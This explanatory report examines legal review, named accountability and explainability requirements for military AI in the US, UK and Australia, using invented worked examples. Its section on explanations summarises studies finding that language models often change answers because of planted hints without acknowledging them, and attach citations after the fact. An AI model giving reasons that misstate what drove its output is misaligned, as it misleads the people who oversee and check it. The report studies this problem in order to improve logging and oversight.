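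4. Seek approval again before fielding. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research. The team now has to demonstrate what it earlier planned, including realistic tests against enemy countermeasures, trained operators and a completed legal review. It also has to show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves, and that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use.
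5. Return to step 3 if a later version falls outside the approval because its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially.

Under the exclusions in step 1, whether the directive covers a piece of software can depend on where it is installed. A program that points out possible targets to the operator of an armed drone is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, so the directive's rules on testing and design apply, but the senior review does not. The same program in a headquarters may not be part of any weapon system, in which case the directive does not apply.

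The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but the waiver does not remove the law-of-war review, which other directives also require. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among the notable AI provisions of the defence act for fiscal 2026, so officials seeking a waiver should check both the statute and the directive.

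The senior review may also have been little used. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either no project had met the criteria or those that did had received waivers. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials said that weapons and other AI projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's broader AI guidelines.

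### The revision ordered in June 2026

The directive's steps may change soon or may have changed already. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and ordered annual reviews after that.

There was no public sign of a new version by early December. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton still described the two-stage senior review as current. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or may not have published the update, so it is unclear what changed, if anything. Anyone who needs approval for a weapon should ask the Pentagon's policy office which text is in force.

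The memorandum calls for "rigorous" testing and controllable systems, but also for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after its release, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Secretary Hegseth that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might provoke such an incident to turn a host country against American bases. He also asked Hegseth about targeting recommendations from decision-support systems, which the 2023 directive largely omits.

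Senators also proposed putting policy on autonomous weapons into statute, which only Congress can amend, whereas a defense secretary can rewrite a directive in 90 days. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would add a section on planning and oversight to the law that governs the armed forces.

Demand for reviews will probably grow. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command for autonomous warfare is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027 and has orders to build uncrewed systems quickly.

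### Legal advisers inside defence firms

Wood and Hamilton doubt that cutting rules will make reviews fast enough. Testing a model can take longer than building its successor, so a review that starts when the weapon is ready may be out of date by the time it ends. If reviewers find a defect, engineers may have to redo every version built on that model.

One proposal is for the United States and other NATO members to place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms. The advisers would comment on designs as they develop, at the company's discretion, and would have no power of oversight. For example, if engineers are deciding whether a drone that loses its radio link should continue its attack or break off, an adviser could explain that reviewers will probably require it to break off. The engineers could then change the design in an afternoon instead of having to recall the drones later.

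One objection is that the adviser may not be independent. Someone who has spent two years helping to shape a weapon will find it hard to call it unlawful, and may hope for a job at the firm. The firm can also choose to seek advice on the easy questions and avoid the awkward ones, yet the adviser's presence might still reassure the officials who later approve the purchase.

These risks are a reason to separate advice from approval, but not to reject the proposal. Article 36 places the duty of review on the state, so an adviser in a company cannot fulfil it. A different lawyer, with no role in the design, should conduct the formal review and receive a record of the advice the firm sought, including any it rejected. The armed forces should also pay the adviser and decide on the adviser's promotion. Sharing this record would reduce the firm's privacy and might make it less willing to seek advice,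 but without the record the reviewer could not tell good early advice from an opinion that simply favoured the firm.

### A loitering munition with new training data

Suppose a state's Article 36 review has approved a loitering munition for use against tanks in open desert, and also in towns if an operator watches the video and can call off the attack. Enemy crews then cover their tanks with tyres, and the software stops recognising them. McKee and Colclough describe this tactic, which comes from a scenario that lawyers and engineers discussed at a symposium in May 2025.

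Engineers retrain the model on recent images from the theatre and test both versions. The figures here are invented for illustration.

| Measure | Old version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Tyre-covered tanks accepted as targets | 40% | 90% |
| Civilian vehicles accepted as targets | 0.2% | 2% |
| Accuracy on a test set that is half tanks, half civilian vehicles | 69.9% | 94% |
| Expected targets in a desert with 10 tanks and 20 civilian vehicles | 4 tanks, 0.04 civilian vehicles | 9 tanks, 0.4 civilian vehicles |
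| Expected targets in a town with 10 tanks and 500 civilian vehicles | 4 tanks, 1 civilian vehicle | 9 tanks, 10 civilian vehicles |

The supplier can truthfully advertise a rise in accuracy from about 70% to 94%, even though the new version is ten times as likely to mistake a civilian vehicle for a tank. In the town, more than half of the vehicles it would accept as tanks are civilian.

The American rules do not make clear whether this update needs a new review. The munition is autonomous under the directive because an operator who tells it to hunt a type of tank has not selected a "specific target group", so it originally needed senior approval. The tyres are a new countermeasure and the model has changed, but officials could argue that the original approval already allowed for camouflage. Under the Army's rule, the intended use is the same, but the expected effects on civilians have changed.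 McKee and Colclough urge the Army to define when retraining on new enemy tactics requires another legal review.

The review should reopen in this case, because approval for towns depended on a low error rate that no longer holds. Reviewers can keep their findings on the warhead and reassess only discrimination and the conditions of use. They might leave the desert approval in place, but in towns either forbid the new version or require an operator to approve each target before the munition attacks.

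Speed is a fair concern, since troops facing tanks that their weapons cannot detect may need an update within hours. McKee and Colclough suggest that headquarters could review a base system and let lawyers in the theatre review modifications. Headquarters could make this safer by fixing limits in advance. With a limit of 0.5% for civilian vehicles, a theatre lawyer could clear an update the same day if it stayed below the limit, but would have to send this one back. The test images must include local civilian traffic, especially lorries carrying tyres, or the check will miss the error that retraining is likely to introduce.

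### Changes that should reopen a review

The general test is whether a change undermines a fact the earlier finding relied on. Some of the changes below involve no new software.

| Change | Why it matters | What to review again |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, or a different model | Errors can appear where the old version made none | Discrimination; conditions |
| A new kind of target, such as people instead of vehicles | Recognising a tank is no evidence of recognising surrender or injury | Nearly everything |
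| A new region, season or density of civilians | The weapon leaves its operating envelope, the conditions in which testers have shown that it works | Discrimination; limits on place and time |
| A new sensor or a lower confidence threshold | The same model may accept more false targets | Discrimination |
| Less supervision, a larger search area or a longer flight | People have fewer chances to notice that the situation has changed | Conditions on control |
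| A new warhead | Injuries and blast effects change | Suffering; specific bans; effects on surroundings |
| New enemy deception, or an unexplained strike | Events have contradicted the test evidence | Whatever finding relied on that evidence |
| A new treaty obligation | The weapon is the same but the law is not | The rule in question |

An operator may be able to lower the confidence threshold with a slider, so the change is easy to miss. If the review assumed that the munition attacks only at 0.95 confidence or above, the setting should be locked or its limits written into the conditions. Replacing a battery with an identical one, or translating a menu accurately, does not need legal review. A software patch that supposedly doesn't affect targeting should still go through the earlier tests, and if the results differ, the legal reviewer needs to see them before the patch reaches the troops.

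## Naming the person who answers for the system

When a retrained model reaches the troops, someone has accepted the risk that it is wrong. Australia's policy requires this to be an identifiable person, called the Accountable Officer. Knowing who that is matters most when something fails, but the name is useful then only if the necessary work was done earlier, each time the system changed hands.

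### How the Australian role works

The Australian Department of Defence requires the Accountable Officer to be a Defence official, which rules out contractors, the software itself and, presumably, committees. Its examples of suitable posts are capability managers (the senior leaders who build up and maintain a capability), capability sponsors and design authorities. It sets no minimum rank and requires no technical qualification.

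The officer's work runs roughly in this order:

1. Take on the role. The policy covers research as well as use, so a prototype needs an officer too.
2. Document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls.
3. Choose a suitable control model, the arrangement by which people direct, supervise or stop the system, and make sure that users have training to match the risk.
4. Monitor the system for unintended bias and harm, and report how staff detect and correct them.
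5. Before leaving the role, tell the next officer about the risks, limitations and controls, including what the control model does and where it falls short.
6. Document the transfer. Defence's own example is the move from acquisition to introduction into service.

An officer who leaves the role still answers for decisions they made in it. Suppose an officer buys a tool that nobody has tested at night, then moves to another job. That officer still has to explain why Defence bought the tool without night testing, while the successor has to explain why troops are still using it at night.

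Delegation, unlike transfer, leaves the person who delegates accountable. If a capability manager lets a major approve software updates, the major answers for how they use that power, but the manager still answers for the capability, including the choice of that major, the instructions and the supervision. If delegation removed accountability, a senior officer could pass responsibility for a dangerous system down to someone with no budget to fix it and no authority to withdraw it.

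### The British and American arrangements

The British officer with the closest title oversees AI across a whole organisation, not a single system. In May 2024 every British defence organisation was nominating an "AI Ethics Senior Accountable Officer", according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024). The ministry soon renamed the role Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). Seventeen organisations have a RAISO, from the Army to the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. RAISOs set up governance, training and ways to escalate problems, and submit yearly assurance statements backed by evidence. The ministry says they are not responsible for technical delivery, assurance of individual systems or operational deployment.

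An investigator has to look in the project's own records to find who answers for a particular British system. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires a statement of who is ultimately accountable for each agreed context of use. Staff must recheck the statement when the context changes. This rule should apply when a classifier is moved from guarding a base to nominating targets, a change that the Australian duty to document transfers might not cover.

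The British directive also sends riskier projects to more senior people for approval. Projects with a "critical" or "severe" ethical risk go to the second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. These arrangements may change, since the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) promised a new strategic approach and more work on the legal and ethical framework.

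The United States assigns accountability through the chain of command. Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), places a duty of care on everyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon with autonomous functions. Combatant commanders, who run operations in a region or specialist field, must also use each weapon in line with its design, testing and operator training. The June 2026 presidential memorandum keeps this approach. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises "clear lines of accountability under the Constitutional chain of command". The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that this leaves accountability with the military rather than external regulators.

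A chain of command handles misuse well because every commander has a superior who can demand an explanation or remove them. It handles defects that began in procurement less well, because combatant commanders and the military departments that buy weapons report to the defense secretary along separate lines. The lowest official with authority over both a bad strike and the faulty update behind it may therefore be the secretary or deputy secretary.

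Better records would help investigators trace a fault. A Senate committee's June draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act would require autonomous weapons to keep records of target selection data and logic, and would set up a repository of failures and near misses. The draft also calls for "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). These provisions may change in the final act.

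### Four kinds of accountability

"Accountability" covers at least four things, and each needs different evidence. Suppose targeting software labels a school bus as a troop carrier, an officer approves a strike, and children die.

**Accountability to a superior** requires the least evidence. The superior only has to show that the official held the post or had the task. The superior can then ask the official to explain what happened and fix it without proving fault, though fault will affect whether the official keeps the job. The Accountable Officer's role mainly secures this kind of accountability.

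Disciplinary or criminal liability requires proof of what a particular person did wrong. For a disciplinary charge, it might be enough to show that an officer had orders to check each label against live video and did not. If the charge is negligence, an officer who was never taught the tool's weaknesses has a better defence.

The state of mind that a prosecutor must prove for a war crime depends on the court. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that wilful attacks on civilians include reckless ones but not merely negligent ones. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. Under either standard, a system's high error rate is weak evidence against an officer who didn't know about it.

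**Command responsibility** concerns a superior's failure to control other people. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches by those under their control. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors who failed to take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it when they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen.

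Article 28 of the Rome Statute turns this failure into criminal liability. For a military commander, a prosecutor has to show:

- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction;
- the commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to;
- the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, punish it or refer it to the authorities;
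- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

The knowledge test is stricter for civilian superiors, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Australia's Criminal Code also departs from the "should have known" standard, making a military commander who did not know of the crimes liable only if the commander was reckless.

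Software is not a subordinate in this sense. If the officer who approved the strike honestly believed that the bus carried troops, there is probably no underlying crime for which Article 28 could hold the commander responsible. Article 28 could apply if analysts were knowingly approving strikes on vehicles that were probably civilian, and the commander heard about it and did nothing. The Cove article that described the ninety-second strike decision treats Articles 86 and 87 as the legal basis for distributing accountability for AI-assisted strikes. They provide only part of that basis, because they do not cover the engineer who trained the model or the procurement official who accepted it.

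**State responsibility** requires proof that the conduct was the state's and that it broke an international obligation. The first is usually easy to prove, because Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. Claimants do not have to identify the guilty individual, and the state cannot excuse itself by blaming its supplier, even if it may recover money under the contract. The second is harder to prove, because lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target breaches IHL. But if the attackers skipped a feasible check, they broke the rule on precaution regardless of what they believed.

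A case from 1988 shows that these kinds of accountability don't always occur together. The American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The crew thought the aircraft was descending to attack, although data from the ship's Aegis combat system showed it was climbing. The crew had to answer to superiors in a Navy investigation, but the Pentagon disciplined nobody. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

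### The argument that nobody can fairly answer

Some philosophers think that naming an officer cannot solve the problem. Andreas Matthias set out the difficulty for learning machines in "The responsibility gap" (2004), and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). Put together, the argument goes like this:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee it and control what caused it.
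2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on its training and later experience, so its makers cannot foresee or control everything it does.
3. A commander cannot either, if the weapon really does select its own targets.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because punishment means nothing to something that cannot suffer.
5. So there are some deaths for which nobody can fairly be responsible.
6. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it.
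7. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Matthias's concern was the gap itself. The last two steps are Sparrow's, as is the point about punishment.

One can reject the third step by focusing on the decision to deploy. A commander may be unable to foresee which vehicle a weapon will misidentify but can know that it misidentifies some, just as a gunner knows that some shells will land off target. Sparrow thought this comparison weakened as weapons became more autonomous, because a stray shell has not selected anything. But a commander can also know that a weapon is unpredictable. The choice to use it near civilians is itself culpable if testers cannot say how often or in what conditions it fails. If they can, the remaining errors look much more like other accidents of war.

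The reply makes the commander responsible only for taking a risk, which is less serious than being responsible for a killing. If the risk was reasonable, there may be nobody to blame. Bereaved families may find this unsatisfying, although they already get the same answer after many conventional strikes.

Another reply is that several people can share responsibility even if none controlled the whole outcome. Under the British directive, an AI system's behaviour is "not solely the responsibility of the operator or the duty holder". Staff must identify who is responsible for contributing factors such as the training data, and analyse how people and machines divide the work to prevent an "accountability gap".

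Sharing responsibility can also dilute it. If twenty people each made a small and excusable mistake, an inquiry may excuse all twenty. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record a related problem. Panel members noted that AI may inform many smaller actions before a targeting decision, and suggested that future doctrine could cover how to track those actions. Australia addresses the dilution of responsibility by keeping everyone accountable for their own contribution and also making one officer answer for the capability as a whole.

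Appointing that officer does not enable them to foresee the system's failures, so the argument still applies to blame and criminal punishment. It is much weaker against the other kinds of accountability. A superior can demand an explanation from an officer who could not have foreseen the failure, and a state can owe compensation even if no individual deserves punishment.

### Blaming the nearest person

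The opposite danger is blaming someone who could not have prevented the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, she argued, a human operator can take the blame for a failure and so protect the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed operators that a valve had received the signal to close, but not whether it had closed. The valve was stuck open and reactor coolant was escaping. Much of the blame went to the operators, although the panel was misleading.

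The officer who approves a software recommendation is in a similar position. In a presentation to the British panel, Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argued that a false output from decision-support software does harm only if a person accepts and acts on it. Safeguards should therefore focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output. The same test can help assign blame. An officer who had 20 seconds, no access to the video and no warning about a known fault could not realistically have done any of these. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is also predictable enough that the people who designed the procedure should have planned for it.

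Senior officers can also be blamed for failures they lacked the means to prevent. An Accountable Officer is in this position if they must accept a system's risks but cannot see the supplier's test data, delay the release or pay for more trials.

### A faulty update and three officers

Suppose Defence uses software that marks possible rocket launchers in drone video. Engineers retrain it to recognise launchers under new camouflage. In trials, the new version finds 90 of 100 launchers, up from 70. It also wrongly marks 24 of 120 well-drilling lorries, up from 3, because a raised drill looks like a launch rail. In this invented example, the figures appear only in an appendix to the test report.

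Colonel Hart, the Accountable Officer during acquisition, accepts the update. Hart hands the system to Colonel Singh, the Accountable Officer once it is in service. Singh delegates its use to Major Moore, who runs a strike cell. The software marks a drilling lorry as a launcher, and Moore approves a strike, which kills three workers.

Without a proper handover record, each officer has a plausible defence. Hart sent the full test report, Singh heard that the update had passed, and Moore saw a confidence score of 0.93. All three accounts may be true, so who is held responsible depends on the record.

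| What the record shows | Who answers for the failure | Possible liability |
|---|---|---|
| Hart knew about the drilling lorries and left them out of the handover | Hart | Disciplinary action against Hart |
| Hart warned Singh and required a second sensor check; Singh did not tell Moore | Singh | Disciplinary action against Singh |
| Moore received the warning and skipped the check | Moore, and Singh too if Singh knew that the cell skipped checks | Disciplinary action; a war crime only if Moore had the required state of mind |
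| The trials included no drilling lorries | Hart, for accepting the update on that evidence | Probably none, unless Hart had reason to know that such lorries were common in the area |

Whichever row applies, Singh is the current Accountable Officer and has to explain what happened and deal with the fault, even if Hart caused it. Singh should start without waiting for an inquiry to assign blame. Under the British directive, if a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. Australia's responsibility as a state depends on whether its forces as a whole took the precautions they could, so it makes little difference which of the three lost the warning.

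### What the handover record must contain

Australia's policy sets the minimum, which covers the transfer itself, the risks, limitations and controls, and the control model. The British directive adds that every model must come with the information people need to judge the risks of using it, and recommends including assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses. After an update, testers have to check old behaviour as well as new. When a system changes hands, the outgoing RAISO must make sure the receiving organisation has proper accountability arrangements, and the incoming RAISO must "understand and accept the risk".

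For the launcher software, a record that lets an investigator assign responsibility would look something like this.

| Entry | In the example | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version and settings | Version 4.2; marks vehicles at 0.90 confidence or above | Which system Singh accepted |
| Names, posts, date and time | Hart to Singh, 3 March, 09:00 | Who was the Accountable Officer when the strike took place |
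| Approved uses and operating envelope | Daylight video over open country | Whether Moore used it outside its limits |
| Errors by type of object, old version and new | Drilling lorries: 3 of 120, now 24 of 120 | Whether Hart disclosed the fault |
| What nobody tested | Rain; dust; cranes | Which risks Singh accepted without evidence |
| Control model and its limits | An operator confirms with a second sensor, which cannot see through cloud | Whether Moore could have caught the error |
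| Delegated powers | Moore may approve strikes; only Singh may lower the threshold | Who had authority to do what |
| Warnings passed to users | Moore's cell briefed on 4 March, with names | Whether Moore knew |
| Singh's questions and signed acceptance | Singh asked for crane tests; Hart refused | Whether Singh examined the risk or just signed |

Much of the technical material may already exist. Britain's Defence AI Centre has published a handbook with templates for model cards, which summarise one model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, and system cards, which cover the wider system and its environment. Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, describes model cards as living documents. Because their contents can change, they are useful to engineers but poor evidence of what Singh knew on 3 March, so the handover record should include a dated copy that nobody can later change.

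The main entries should fit on a page or two, with the test report attached. Hart technically disclosed the problem with drilling lorries by sending the appendix, but a busy successor is unlikely to find the warning there. Hart's engineers could convey it better by showing Singh and Moore a drilling lorry that the software marks as a launcher.

After a strike, investigators also need to connect the handover to what happened. The Cove's contributor proposes that, for each AI-assisted strike, units record the model, its confidence score, the checks made and any doubtful training data. Event logs would show what was on Moore's screen. If the unit recorded version 4.2 but Singh signed for version 4.1, someone installed an update outside the handover, and the investigation should start with that update.

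Defence's policy does not say what happens if the incoming officer refuses to sign, or if the post is vacant for a month between officers. The safest rule is that Hart remains the Accountable Officer until Singh accepts the system in writing. If Singh refuses because of the drilling lorries, the old version stays in service while the engineers fix the new one.

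## Making outputs explainable and traceable

A good handover record shows that Colonel Singh accepted version 4.2 of the launcher software and knew its error rates, but not why that version marked one particular drilling lorry as a launcher. The Australian Department of Defence requires, under the heading "Explainable", that the "function and relationship between inputs and outputs" of AI be traceable, and that the technology allow meaningful interaction with people. Traceability means being able to follow how a system's inputs led to its outputs, but the policy does not specify how closely.

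### Three readings of the requirement

On the strictest reading, engineers must be able to explain what the model's parts do, in terms a person can follow, and show that those parts caused the label "launcher".

On a looser reading, traceability means keeping a record from which a reviewer can reconstruct the data, model version and settings behind an output. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it in roughly this way. Keeping such a record requires storage, version control and accurate clocks, but not an understanding of the model's internal workings.

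The requirement could also mean that operators get reasons they can use while making a decision. The explanation would have to be short enough to read before deciding, and operators would need something to check it against. The policy's wording on interaction with people supports this reading.

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) calls for auditing, logging, and users who understand both a result and how the system derived it. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, distinguishes between audiences by what they need in its guidance on machine learning. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need deep insight into the system, while a pilot needs an explanation that is relevant, valid and on time.

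| | Rule-based software | Image classifier | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account of inner workings | Yes | In part | No |
| Record for reconstruction | Yes | Yes, if the unit saves the image and the exact model | Mostly; rerunning it depends on the supplier |
| Reasons usable at the time | Yes, if the rules are few enough to read | In part: image region, confidence, known confusions | In part: sources that the user can open |

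If a rule flags any vehicle over ten metres long with a raised rail, an engineer can point to the rule and the two measurements that triggered it. Anyone with an image classifier's file can repeat the millions of multiplications behind an output, but that doesn't explain the output. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) accepts that it can be "difficult or impossible" to explain an individual decision in terms people understand.

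Frontier models' answers are also harder to reproduce. The models usually pick each word at random from a weighted list, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Many run on the supplier's computers, and the supplier may retire the version that a unit used. A unit should therefore save each answer rather than rely on generating it again.

The strictest reading is hard to reconcile with the policy, which expressly covers frontier models, because Defence is unlikely to have included a technology that could never comply. The more sensible reading is that every system needs the record, and that operators also need usable reasons wherever they act on an output. Britain's wording is clearer on this point. The official text in *What does Understanding mean in the context of AI development* allows an audit to examine the system itself or only what it produces, provided the result satisfies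 the people accountable.

### How the explanation methods work

Feature attribution estimates how much each part of an input affected the output. In one method for images, an engineer covers a patch, runs the classifier again and measures how much the score changes. For example, covering the raised drill might lower the launcher score from 0.93 to 0.41, while covering the wheels lowers it only to 0.90. Software can colour each patch by the size of this change to produce a saliency map. Another method, local approximation, makes many slightly altered copies of the image and fits a simple formula to the classifier's outputs for them.

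These maps show where the evidence was, but they don't show whether it was good. If a drilling lorry is mistaken for a launcher, a map that highlights the drill is accurate, but a real launcher would produce much the same map with the rail highlighted. An operator who doesn't know about drilling lorries may even find the map reassuring.

Systems that search a collection of documents before answering commonly cite their sources. The search software finds passages that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt, and the language model writes an answer with references to them. The reader can then open the cited passages. However, the model may have produced a statement from its training and attached a reference that happens to match it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) treats a citation as faithful only if the document causally influenced the statement.

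Written reasoning, often called chain of thought, is text that a model generates before its final answer. Each new word depends partly on the words before it, so the reasoning can affect the answer. But details in the prompt can affect the answer too, and nothing ensures that they appear in the reasoning.

### Whether explanations match what the model did

Researchers plant hints in questions to test whether a model's written reasoning acknowledges what changed its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to an answer, such as a remark that an expert favours it. When a hint changed the answer, Young checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. Over 41,832 runs, the acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Young cites earlier tests by Chen and colleagues that found rates of 25%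 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Measured faithfulness depends heavily on the checker. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), applied three automatic checkers to the same 10,276 changed answers and got overall faithfulness rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, one checker counted 97.3% of cases as faithful and a stricter one counted 53.9%, because the reasoning usually mentioned the opinion but often did not present it as a reason for the answer. The model Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under one checker and seventh under another, so a buyer should not compare suppliers' faithfulness scores without knowing how each supplier measured them.

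A multiple-choice test with planted hints is very different from the work of an intelligence cell, and newer models may do better. Still, a remark like the expert's would be ordinary in military use. An analyst might type that the commander thinks a building is a headquarters, and the model might agree for that reason but cite vehicle movements instead. The log should therefore keep the full prompt. It should also keep the reasoning text along with the answer, because Young found, using a keyword search, that about 87.5% of reasoning texts acknowledged the hints, compared with only 28.6% of final answers.

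Citations have a similar weakness. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) tested one model by inserting a statement it had already cited into unrelated documents. The model cited those documents for the statement in 116 of 936 cases, or 12%. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that on questions based on Wikipedia, about one in seven citations was unfaithful. They also tested three search agents whose training rewarded correct answers. Two cited no more faithfully than the model they were built on, and the third was slightly worse.

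If a cited passage supports a statement in the model's answer, an analyst can rely on the statement even if the model never used the passage. But an investigator tracing an error needs to know whether the model used it. If an answer cited an informant's report that turns out to be false, the investigator may conclude that the report caused the error, when the model would have given the same answer without it.

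Examining a model's internal signals does not yet settle such questions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reviews methods that compare a model's written reasoning with these signals, and warns that the chosen signals may capture only part of the computation. An engineer can learn something from these methods, but they do not fully explain what caused the model's answer.

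### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Even a faithful explanation may not help an operator notice a mistake. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several other studies in which explanations made people agree with a system more often, whether or not it was right.

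According to research summarised in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations reduce blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites evidence that people question a system more when its highlighting and its text disagree. When both are wrong in the same way, they mislead people.

None of these experiments involved choosing targets under fire, so they cannot be used to predict a strike cell's error rate. But they suggest showing the operator the original video frame beside photographs of a launcher and a drilling lorry, with a note that the software marks one drilling lorry in five as a launcher. This will probably help more than a confident paragraph about why the vehicle is a launcher, because the operator can check the frame against the photographs without trusting the software.

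### The electronic-warfare objection

Some systems act too fast for anyone to read an explanation, and change so often that test results from last month no longer apply. *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force*, published in The Strategist in May 2026 by an author whose company works on such systems, argues that Australia's requirement would keep them out of the force.

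Electronic warfare is the effort to use the radio spectrum and deny it to an enemy, for instance by jamming the link between a drone and its pilot. Older jammers match each signal to a library and send a programmed response. "Cognitive" systems choose responses to unfamiliar signals and learn from the results, so their models may change by the hour. The author thinks forces need cognitive systems urgently. In a 2025 exercise in Estonia, about ten operators with cheap drones put two NATO battalions out of action in half a day.

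The objection then runs as follows:

1. Defence requires the relationship between inputs and outputs to be traceable.
2. Even the developers of leading AI models cannot trace an input through billions of parameters, so the standard is "unachievable in practice" for a system that also learns in the field.
3. Defence holds named officials accountable for what the system does.
4. Officials will therefore avoid fielding systems whose behaviour they cannot fully predict.

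The author accepts the standard for weapons that kill, but not for unarmed jammers, whose effects are reversible. The author concedes that a jammer can cut off civilian communications, but would instead base accountability on how rigorously people tested the system and how they organised its supervision. The author argues that soldiers already work under such a rule, because they are held responsible for behaving reasonably and not for outcomes they could not have foreseen.

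If "traceable" means an account of inner workings, the second step is right about any system built on a large neural network. It is not right about every system that learns. *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a radio that learns to avoid a jammer by Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimated value for each action in each situation. After each action, a standard version of the rule is:

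new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best next value − old value)

Here α sets how fast the radio learns, and γ sets how much later rewards count. If the old value is 0.40, the reward is 1, the best next value is 0.50, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.8, the new value is 0.50. An engineer with a log of situations, actions and rewards could redo every step by hand. Larger learning systems are harder to follow, but a system's size has to be established case by case, not by comparison with frontier models.

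If "traceable" means keeping a record from which events can be reconstructed, a system that learns in the field can still be traceable, but it must record more. Suppose a jammer's model has ten million parameters of four bytes each. Saving a copy every ten minutes for twelve hours would take about 3 gigabytes, which is easy to store. Recording 100 megahertz of raw spectrum could take about 1.4 terabytes an hour, so the jammer would have to keep only the seconds around each transmission. Recovering the log is harder. An enemy may destroy the jammer or capture it, so the log needs both a strong box and encryption.

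When a jammer reacts in milliseconds, its operator cannot weigh the reasons for each response as it happens, but can do so before switching the jammer on, given a list of the frequencies it may jam, those it must leave alone (such as ambulance radio), and its test results against unfamiliar signals. These frequency limits can stay fixed while the model learns.

The proposed alternative therefore works well in place of the account of inner workings, and Britain already has something close to it. The UK Ministry of Defence says a system's effectiveness and performance are what matter, which makes testing critically important when nobody can explain an individual operation. The ministry also requires staff to record where data came from and keep it under version control. Its plans for systems that learn in use should cover how people will control and assure the changes. EASA (2026) is also extending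 its draft guidance to reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning.

Testing and supervision cannot replace logs, because they depend on them. A test report describes the version that testers saw, and only a log can show how much the jammer has changed since. An investigator can ask soldiers what they saw and why they fired, but if a jammer silenced a hospital's radio, the investigator has only the log and the supervisor's memory.

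The article predicts deterrence but gives no example of it. The prediction is plausible, since an official who reads "traceable" in the strictest sense would be signing for something impossible. Defence could remove much of the problem by adding a sentence of guidance saying that a reconstructable record is enough. It could also make clear that a jammer may need less rigour than a missile, which its rule on proportionate controls already allows.

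### What a log must hold

With a full record, investigators can run the saved input through the saved model and check whether it produces the same output. They can then change one thing at a time. If covering the drill makes the label disappear, they have found the likely cause, even months after the strike and with no explanation recorded at the time.

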